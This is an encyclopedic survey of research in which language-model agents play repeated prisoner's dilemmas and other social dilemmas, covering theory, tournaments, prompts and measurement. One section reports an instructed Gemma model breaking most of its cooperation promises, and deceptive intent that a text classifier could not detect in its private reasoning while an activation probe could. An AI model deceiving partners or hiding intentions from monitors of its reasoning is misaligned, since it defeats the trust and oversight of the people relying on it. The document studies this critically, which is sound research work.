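# Cooperation, conflict and persuasion among language-model agents in repeated games

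## Game theory and the set-up of language-model players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Examples include two competing firms setting prices and two rival states deciding how much to spend on arms. Since about 2023, researchers have also used it to study large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have several models play a game for many rounds and record which ones cooperate, which break promises and how many points each scores. A model set up to play in this way is called an *agent*. It has a role, a goal, a memory of past play and a set of permitted moves, and a program prompts it at each turn.

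Most tests of language models involve one model working alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified only two tests of multi-agent systems among the hundreds that public leaderboards tracked in April 2026. Games help fill that gap because their theory is old and exact, so researchers can work out beforehand what a self-interested player should do and compare the models' choices with that.

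### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners, held separately, must each either stay silent or confess and incriminate the other. Game theorists call staying silent *cooperating* and confessing *defecting*, and they usually express the payoffs as points instead of prison terms. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

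| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row the higher payoff in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating. In symbols, action a strictly dominates action a′ for player i if uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) for every combination a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions, where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The same reasoning holds for Column. If both players follow it, they get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

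Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0.

A game with this structure is called a *social dilemma*. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Social dilemmas can have any number of players. In the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player earns 1.5 points if all contribute to a common pool and 1 point if nobody does. A player always earns half a point more by not contributing, so a lone free-rider earns 2.

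All this assumes that the payoffs represent everything a player cares about. For language models, the payoffs are only points named in a text, and a model may not pursue them, so Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total. If a player valued the other's points as much as its own, its payoff would be the sum of the two numbers in each cell. Against a cooperator, that sum is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, it is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperation would therefore dominate, and the game would no longer be a dilemma.

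### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

In a repeated game, a player can punish a defection by defecting in a later round. Whether this threat deters defection depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. No round follows round 10, so they treat it as a one-round game and both defect. In round 9 they both foresee this, and nothing they do can change what happens in round 10, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating and defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round 8, round 7, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called *backward induction*. It shows that constant defection is the only *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium that is still rational at every point the game could reach.

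People do not defect throughout such games, as backward induction predicts. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play one a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, apart from the last few rounds. The argument for constant defection also needs strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. Each must also keep expecting defection in the next round even after a long run of mutual cooperation. If one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other simply copies its partner's last move, both can rationally cooperate until near the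 end.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, told their models that each game would last ten rounds. Constant defection is the textbook answer under that rule, so a model that defects throughout has not made a mistake. Cooperating for a while isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning either, because it can make sense if the partner is likely to do the same.

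### When an uncertain end can sustain cooperation

The usual way to block backward induction is to end the game at random. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, the *continuation probability*, and otherwise stops. Players therefore have no known final round from which to reason backward. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or five rounds when δ = 0.8. A larger δ gives future payoffs more weight in a player's current choice.

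How large must it be? Take first the harshest threat, which game theorists call *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. Against such a partner, a player who always cooperates expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

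δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection. The calculation is the same in every round because the expected future is the same. The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither can do better by deviating alone.

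*Tit-for-tat* is milder. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. (It became famous when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.) A player who defects against it can make peace by cooperating in the next round, at the price of one round as the victim. That player's payoffs run 5, 0, 3, 3, … where steady cooperation would have brought 3, 3, 3, 3, …. The detour gains 2 points now and loses 3 points one round later, which count for only 3δ. It does not pay if 2 ≤ 3δ, or

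δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Permanent defection against tit-for-tat brings the same payoffs as it does against grim trigger, so the threshold for deterring it is also 1/2. Sustaining cooperation therefore requires meeting the higher threshold. At least with these payoffs, a forgiving strategy needs a longer expected future than an unforgiving one.

Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and each goes on receiving 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5. Whenever δ is above 2/3, the victim would have done better to ignore the first defection and return to 3 a round, so tit-for-tat is in general not subgame perfect. If both players make errors at any steady rate, their long-run average falls to 2.25 each, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin.

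The experiments mostly stay above these thresholds. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), one version of the game stops after each turn with a probability of 5%, so δ is 0.95, while another runs for a fixed 50 rounds. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube come closer to the threshold in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), where they use exactly the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and tell the models that there is a 70% chance of another round. Their design is harder to compare with theory because the program actually runs every game for 30 rounds, a length that a true 70% rule would reach about once in 31,000 games, and flips each intended move with a probability of 10% to imitate accidents. Two grim-trigger players would then have only a 12% chance of getting through ten rounds without a flip, so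 the noise-free threshold of 1/2 no longer applies.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Both derivations are instances of a general result called the *folk theorem*, because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If players value future payoffs enough, almost any feasible pattern of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version suited to social dilemmas. If every player prefers an outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, then for a high enough δ the players can sustain that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof uses the grim-trigger idea that everyone keeps to the better outcome until someone deviates, after which the players return to the one-round equilibrium.

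The theorem establishes which outcomes are possible but does not determine which will occur. Permanent defection by everyone remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, because nobody gains by being the only cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fraction of rounds in which both players cooperate can even take any value from zero to one in equilibrium. The theory is therefore consistent with two models cooperating in every round, in some rounds or in none when δ = 0.8.

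Theory can still show whether a model's play is a good reply to the partner it actually meets. For example, cooperating forever with a player who always defects is a poor reply at any δ. But when a game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players reach. That may depend on habit, the players' expectations of each other, or conversation.

### Cheap talk

Many of the experiments let the agents exchange messages. *Cheap talk* means messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as talk that does not directly affect payoffs. It can still affect them indirectly, by changing what the listener does.

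In their examples, a firm must place a new employee, Sally, without knowing her ability. In one version, she prefers the demanding job if her ability is high and the easier job if it is low, so she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. In another, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. Between these extremes, when interests are partly shared, talk can be vague but still informative.

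In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives the listener no reason to cooperate, even if the listener fully believes it, because defection is the best reply to either move. In a repeated game, both players prefer lasting cooperation to lasting defection, and a message can help them settle on cooperation or explain an accidental defection. But a player that plans to exploit its partner also wants to be trusted, so a friendly message alone is weak evidence of good intentions.

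Ignoring all talk is also always an equilibrium. If the listener ignores what is said, the speaker has no reason to do anything but babble, and if the speaker babbles, the listener has no reason to pay attention. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium is of this kind, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024). Farrell and Rabin do not expect people to babble or ignore each other when they share a language and have no reason to deceive. They note that people seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory suggests.

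### How a model plays a round

A language model takes in text and produces text. It usually keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an ordinary computer program has to run the game and supply the model's memory. A typical round goes roughly as follows.

1. **Rules.** The program writes the payoff matrix out in sentences, one for each combination of moves, and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Akata and colleagues label the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. Tirapongprasert and colleagues call them Cooperate and Defect. The prompt also gives the number of rounds or the chance of continuing, and often a goal or a personality.
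2. **History.** The program adds a record of earlier rounds. Some researchers include every round, while Tewolde and colleagues include only the last three in their main experiments.
3. **Private reasoning.** In many studies the model first writes out its thinking where the other players cannot read it. Text of this kind in which a model states its intentions is a *private plan*. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ask for a short statement of strategy before round 1, which the model never sees again.
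4. **Move.** The model must state its choice in a fixed form. In the same experiment this is a line that begins with "ACTION:" followed by one word, which the program extracts, or *parses*.
5. **Message.** If the rules allow talk, the model writes something for the other players, either before the move or after it.
6. **Update.** Once all moves are in, the program works out the payoffs, adds the round to the history and starts again.

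Small choices in this loop can change what an experiment measures. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell players in the prompt that they may exchange messages before they choose, but their program collects each message after the move and shows it to the partner at the start of the next round. A message such as "I will cooperate this round" therefore arrives too late to influence the round it refers to.

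The wording of the instructions matters even more. All the players in that study are copies of one small model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. With a neutral instruction, the model broke about 1% of its promises to cooperate. With two added sentences, which told it to put its own payoff first and allowed it to consider deceiving its opponent, it broke 84%. This shows that the model can play a deceptive role when assigned one, but is not evidence of how often it would deceive unprompted.

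### What researchers can measure

Moves are the simplest data. A researcher can record how often a model cooperates, whether it is the first to defect, and how it responds to each combination of moves in the previous round. Researchers can also compare a model's moves with known strategies. Tirapongprasert and colleagues replayed each game through a software library of such strategies and counted how often each strategy would have made the same move as the model.

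The same study compared players' messages with their moves to estimate how much a message reduces uncertainty about the sender's next move. One bit would settle a choice between two equally likely moves. Messages from neutral and benevolent players carried about half a bit each, while those from deceptive players carried 0.02 bits.

Private plans need careful interpretation, even though they seem to be the most revealing record of why a model moved as it did. When the deceptive players promised cooperation, a simple classifier (a program that sorts texts by the words they contain) did no better than chance at identifying from their private reasoning whether they meant to keep the promise. A second classifier, which used the model's internal activations instead of its text, separated the two cases perfectly. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model represents an intention to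 deceive without writing it down. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. The activations also come from the point at which the model states its move, so the second classifier may have detected the choice to defect rather than a plan to lie about it.

Payoff scores are easy to misread as measures of cooperation, but they measure one player's success. Akata and colleagues divide a model's score by the most it could have earned had both players acted in its favour. In their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, a model scores only 0.8 if both players cooperate in every round, and 1 if it always defects against a partner who always cooperates.

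A model's score also depends on its opponents. The same neutral Gemma player averaged 2.33 points a round against another neutral player and 1.55 against a deceptive one. Defecting every time is the best strategy against partners who cooperate unconditionally, but against grim-trigger players it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round. Tewolde and colleagues accordingly hold that an agent's performance in such games can be measured only relative to a population of agents, and a ranking of models may change when the entrants do.

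One partial remedy is to add opponents that follow a fixed script, so that every model faces the same strategies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 of these opponents in its cooperation games, including unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a generous tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections, and a player that chooses at random. Such scripts respond only to moves, though, so a study of promises or persuasion still needs a model or a person as the other player.

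## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players

Most experiments in which language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma follow the pattern set by Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments. Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the game against one another, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won both tournaments, although the other entrants in the second, larger one knew how the first had ended. It never outscored an opponent in a single match, because a player that only copies its opponent can at best tie. It won overall because it settled into steady cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs lost points in long exchanges of defections.

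Axelrod also simulated what would happen if each program's share of the field grew with its score. Programs that relied on exploiting naive opponents did well at first and declined once those opponents disappeared.

Researchers have since collected about 240 strategies from Axelrod's tournaments and later work. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, a team at Microsoft had language models play against these strategies, and the models did about as well as tit-for-tat. They mostly cooperated with cooperative opponents and shifted towards defection against hostile ones. The team also compared how fast models and people adjust when an opponent changes strategy mid-game, but only ten people took part, and the paper is inconsistent about which adjusted faster.

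### Selection among models and classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, returned to Axelrod's idea of a changing population. Their main tournaments had 24 players, two copies each of 12 kinds. Two kinds were language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google's Gemini family. The other ten were classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, its generous variant, grim trigger and a random player. The rest need a word of explanation:

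- *Suspicious tit-for-tat* opens with a defection and then copies.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1.
- *Gradual* answers an opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on, and cooperates twice after each punishment.
- *Prober* defects in the second round as a test. It plays tit-for-tat if the opponent lets this pass and defects for the rest of the match if not.
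- *Alternator* switches between cooperation and defection whatever happens.
- *Bayesian* keeps estimating which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to the likeliest one.

A tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player met every other, which makes 276 matches. The prompt gave each model the chance that the match would end after the round, told it to maximise its total score and asked for a short rationale before the move. After each phase, the number of copies of a strategy changed according to

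N′ = N × (F / F̄)²,

where N is the current number of copies, F the strategy's average score per move and F̄ the average of F over all surviving strategies. The program then rounded the results and adjusted them to keep the total at 24.

Three of the tournaments used the same pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in the chance that a match would end after each round. The table shows their results alongside a player's expected payoff in one match against tit-for-tat. The two expected-payoff columns use the formulas in the previous section and ignore the cap of 30 rounds per match.

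| Chance of ending | δ | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI model's cooperation rate | Copies in phase 5 (Gemini, OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% | 2, 3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% | 2, 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% | 16, 0 |

In the first two conditions, δ is above both thresholds derived earlier, 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat. In the third it is below both, so no threat of later punishment can make steady cooperation worthwhile. The theory therefore predicts Gemini's fall to 2%, but not its smaller drop from 85% to 77%, because at δ = 0.75 steady cooperation with tit-for-tat still earns 50% more than steady defection.

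OpenAI's model kept cooperating even though matches lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, and it died out by the third phase. Only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat were left at the end. Suspicious tit-for-tat always defects in the first round and Gemini almost always did, and the first round made up most of the average match.

The OpenAI model's cooperation rate rose to 96% when each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, but this does not show that the model became more trusting. About three quarters of all moves in that condition were first moves, so a player that opens with cooperation and retaliates later will almost automatically have a high rate. The model still retaliated about five times out of six when an opponent had exploited it and the match continued. Its mistake was to open with cooperation at all. In one rationale, it cited the 75% chance of ending and then recommended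 cooperation as a way to build trust.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such rationales guide the models' moves. In a coded sample, about 95% of Gemini's rationales and about 76% of those from OpenAI's model mentioned the length of the game, which fits the difference in how the two models adapted. This is a correlation, and the samples are very small where they matter most, with just ten rationales from OpenAI's model in the 75% condition.

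Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Gemini's cooperation rates rest on many moves, and a drop from 77% to 2% is too large to be luck, but each final population comes from a single run of a random process. The final populations also depend on rounding. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third copy, or 13% below it to lose one. In the 25% condition, no population changed in any phase. This may only mean that all the scores stayed within that band, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call it an equilibrium "sweet spot".

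The models were also small and cheap for their time, so the Gemini and OpenAI results may not hold for the two companies' models in general. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* offers weak evidence that size matters. It reports an informal round robin of more than 100 models in which larger versions defected less than smaller versions of the same model.

### Four rates that describe a playing style

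Two players can have the same overall cooperation rate but play very differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. For example, P(C|CD) is the probability that a model cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected. The table gives these rates for some classic strategies and for the models, all in games with a 10% chance of ending after each round.

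| Player | After both cooperated, P(C\|CC) | After being exploited, P(C\|CD) | After exploiting, P(C\|DC) | After both defected, P(C\|DD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, among classic strategies | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, among classic strategies | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
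| GPT-4o mini, in the three-model run | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the three-model run | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, in the three-model run | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

The players differ little in the first column, since almost any player keeps cooperating when cooperation is going well. The second column measures forgiveness, and the third shows whether a player returns to cooperation after a defection that went unpunished. A high rate in the fourth column means that the player tries to end a run of mutual defection.

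Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's model as forgiving, but among the classic strategies both were closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. The contrast is sharper in the last three rows, which come from a tournament with three language models, the Bayesian player and a random player. There, GPT-4o mini forgave an exploitation three times as often as before, although the chance of the game ending was the same. The rates are averages over the situations that particular opponents create, so they can change with a different set of opponents. Claude, the most forgiving of the three models, ended with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for OpenAI's model.

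Earlier models differed from one another just as much. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and were especially forgiving towards opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated.

### Retaliation and taking turns

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 forgives by pairing it with a scripted player that defects in the first round and cooperates in the remaining nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the other nine. Because the scripted player never retaliated, this earned GPT-4 90 points under the study's payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, while returning to cooperation would have earned 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten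 rounds. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating.

In a second game, the *Battle of the Sexes*, GPT-4 played in a way that lowered its own score. The two players in this game want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If both choose the first player's favourite, that player gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose the second player's favourite, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this problem by taking turns. Against a scripted player that alternated in this way, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. The two therefore matched in only half the rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

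A model may predict its partner's moves correctly and still fail to use the predictions when it chooses its own. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards. It began to alternate its own choices once they had it make this prediction before each one. The same instruction helped in an experiment with 195 human participants, where pairs coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes and cooperated slightly more often in the prisoner's dilemma, although people's scores rose only in the Battle of the Sexes.

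### Changed payoffs, instructions and endings

Researchers who only watch whole games can't learn how a model would respond to defection if its opponents always cooperate. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* by asking each model separately what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of a previous round. They asked each of these five questions 50 times. A model's answers give a complete *memory-one strategy*, a rule that depends only on the previous round, so the researchers could calculate how it would fare against any opponent.

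With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the neutral labels L and R, all five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, but they differed in how they responded after either player defected. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 played *Forgiver*, which defects after being exploited and otherwise cooperates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to win-stay, lose-shift. GPT-5 fell between that strategy and Forgiver, and Llama 3.3 resembled a generous tit-for-tat.

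Next, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt giving the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. Gemini became less willing to cooperate as the chance rose, as Payne and Alloui-Cros also found with a smaller Gemini model. GPT-5 also adjusted in the expected direction. Claude played Forgiver throughout. Llama switched to grim trigger when the sentence was added, regardless of the chance it gave.

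Claude's constant use of Forgiver is a mistake. An opponent that always defects against Forgiver receives 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, because Forgiver retaliates once and then responds to mutual defection by cooperating again. The average is 3, the same as steady cooperation earns. If the game may end at any time, each 5 counts for more than the 1 that follows it, so constant defection does better than steady cooperation at any δ below 1. Claude's strategy still won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated between the five models' strategies, but most of its rivals cooperated by default, so the tournaments seldom tested this weakness.

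The researchers also varied x, the amount a player gives up by cooperating. The payoff was 10 for mutual cooperation, 10 + x for exploiting a cooperator, x for mutual defection, and 0 for the exploited player. As x rose from 0 towards 10, most of the models became less cooperative, as theory predicts. GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to almost constant defection. Claude again played Forgiver until x reached 10, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same payoff.

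In games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 always defected in the last round, while the other four models cooperated to the end. Cooperating early in such a game is defensible, but in the last round defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. GPT-5 never defected earlier, so none of the models followed the full backward induction, which leads to defection in every round.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt could outweigh all of this. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, although the original prompt already stated that the reward was the total number of points. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect with small open models. Those trained to reason step by step tended to pursue immediate gains, and a brief reminder to optimise the total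 over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more. This reminder and the instruction to maximize points both concern the model's own score, but only the reminder draws attention to later rounds.

Less meaningful changes to the prompt also affect play. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports significant differences in prisoner's dilemma play after changes to the format of a persona, the wording of the instructions or the presentation of past rounds. A cooperation rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

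### Strategies written as programs

In 2025, Richard Willis and three co-authors proposed having a model write a complete strategy in words instead of choosing each move. A model then turns the text into a computer program, and the programs play the game. This takes less computation than querying the model every round, and people can read the strategy before anyone uses it.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. Each model wrote programs for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The standard prompt used the language of game theory, a disguised prompt presented the dilemma as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and a third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

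Zúñiga Bolívar used the payoffs in a *Moran process*, a model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, one agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its average payoff, and its copy replaces an agent picked at random. This continues until all agents are of one type. Each run had 12 agents, and each condition had 500 runs. Every agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random program with that attitude for each match. The benchmark for each attitude is its share of the starting population, because it would take over in that share of runs if all attitudes earned the same.

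With four agents of each attitude and no noise, cooperative populations were the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral populations narrowly led in the other two. The aggressive share is a better measure than this count, because many of the gaps were tiny and neutral programs also cooperated with each other most of the time. That share ranged from 2% to 27%, below the benchmark of 33%. The table gives it for two of the prompts, with the disguised prompt second in each pair.

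| Model | Equal start, no noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2%, 5% | 12%, 32% | 60%, 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2%, 24% | 24%, 65% | 61%, 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14%, 19% | 36%, 60% | 63%, 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2%, 12% | 22%, 46% | 52%, 66% |

With an aggressive majority, eight of the 12 agents were aggressive, so by chance alone they would take over in 67% of runs, which is the benchmark for the last two columns. Without noise, aggressive agents always fell short of this benchmark. With noise, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs across all three prompts, at most ten points above it. In most combinations, noise removed much of the cooperators' advantage without giving aggressive agents an advantage.

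Zúñiga Bolívar calls the overall pattern a cooperative bias. It is weak evidence of what the models would choose unprompted, since the instructions assigned the attitudes. The process measures how well a model's aggressive programs perform compared with its cooperative ones. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs defected almost constantly, met retaliation and earned less than half as much as its cooperative programs. Matches of 1,000 rounds also favour cooperation, because a first-round gain of two points hardly matters over that many rounds.

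The differences between developers are hard to interpret because each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so a difference in programming skill could look like a difference in disposition. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, avoided this problem by using one model to convert the strategies of four Chinese models. Cooperative populations were the most common outcome in six of 12 combinations with that converter and in nine with a different one. Aggressive outcomes again stayed below 33% from an equal start without noise. Under the standard prompt, they ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

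The ranking of companies also varies between studies. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) selected agents over generations in a game of giving to others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models.

### Are newer models worse in large groups?

The first version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this picture. It reported that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The revised version no longer makes that comparison. It tests three current models and finds a strong effect of group size.

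In the revised experiments, Willis and colleagues again had models write programs, this time under either a selfish or a collective instruction. The programs played three multiplayer social dilemmas, where each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In a simulated population of 512, users then tended to copy the model and instruction of those who had earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, groups of four ended at 65%, 57% and 91% in the three games. Groups of 64 ended at 4%, 23% and 15%, and most of their users had chosen the selfish instruction.

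The rules explain much of the gap. In the public goods game, each contributed point is doubled and split equally among all players, so a contributor loses half a point in a group of four and 0.97 points in a group of 64. Retaliation also works badly in a large anonymous group, because a player who stops contributing punishes everyone. A two-player match has neither problem. The results are therefore compatible with Zúñiga Bolívar's. Without the first version's comparison, they give no reason to think that newer models cooperate less than older ones.

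### The memorisation objection

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games in the social sciences, and the models' training text almost certainly contains many accounts of tit-for-tat. A model might only be repeating what it learned from that text, in which case its moves would be a poor guide to its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The Microsoft tournament is especially open to this objection because its prompt named the game, used Axelrod's payoffs and set the models against published strategies.

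Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that models could not have relied on stored answers in their tournaments, because the chance of the game ending varied and some opponents were other language models. This is a good argument against the idea that models replay memorised sequences of moves, but a weaker one against the idea that they recall general lessons, because "defect when the future is short" is itself a textbook lesson. The differences among models are better evidence against simple recall, since GPT-4o plays grim trigger where Claude plays Forgiver, even though their training text must overlap heavily.

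Changing the stakes tests the objection more directly. Akata and colleagues relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and told GPT-4 that it was in a cooking competition or a joint project. It remained unforgiving in nearly all versions and never learned to take turns. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, most models changed their strategy as cooperating meant giving up a larger payoff, which they would not have done if they were following a memorised rule. Claude's consistent use of Forgiver, however, does look like a fixed rule.

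Disguising a game helps only if the model does not recognise it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested this by rewriting the rules of other games, tic-tac-toe and Nim, while keeping their structure the same. Most models played about as well as before. They often named the original game in their reasoning under the milder disguises, but much less often under the harder ones. Their performance mostly did not drop even then, which suggests that they did not depend on recognising the game.

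In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompt raised the share of aggressive outcomes in every comparison in the table above, from 2% to 24% in one case. The aggressive programs had become more effective. Those of GPT-5.4 Mini earned 2.4 points a round against cooperative programs, up from 1.1 under the standard prompt. One plausible reason is that the words "aggressive" and "prisoner's dilemma" together suggest a player who always defects, and who therefore does badly against retaliation, while the disguised prompt suggests a tough trade negotiator, who is more flexible. Having to translate a trade strategy back into the game may also have contributed. In either case, part of the cooperators' advantage under the standard prompt came from its vocabulary. Both of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies used only English prompts, even for the Chinese models, so they don't show whether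 the advantage would hold in other languages.

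## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to make cooperation worthwhile: repeated play with the same partner, information about how a new partner had treated earlier ones, a mediator that players could let move for them, and contracts with payments attached. Six models played under every arrangement: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without its reasoning mode, counted as two.

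### One round with nothing added

The models first played four social dilemmas once, with no mechanism in place. Two of these were the three-player public goods game described earlier and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The others were new to language-model research:

- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the dearer one earns the lower price minus 2. Asking 4 against a rival who asks 5 therefore brings 6 instead of 5, and the same reasoning leads both sellers down to 2.
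- In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, while the partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, both get 10. If the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

The five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated in about half of its choices, but in only about a fifth of its choices in the public goods game.

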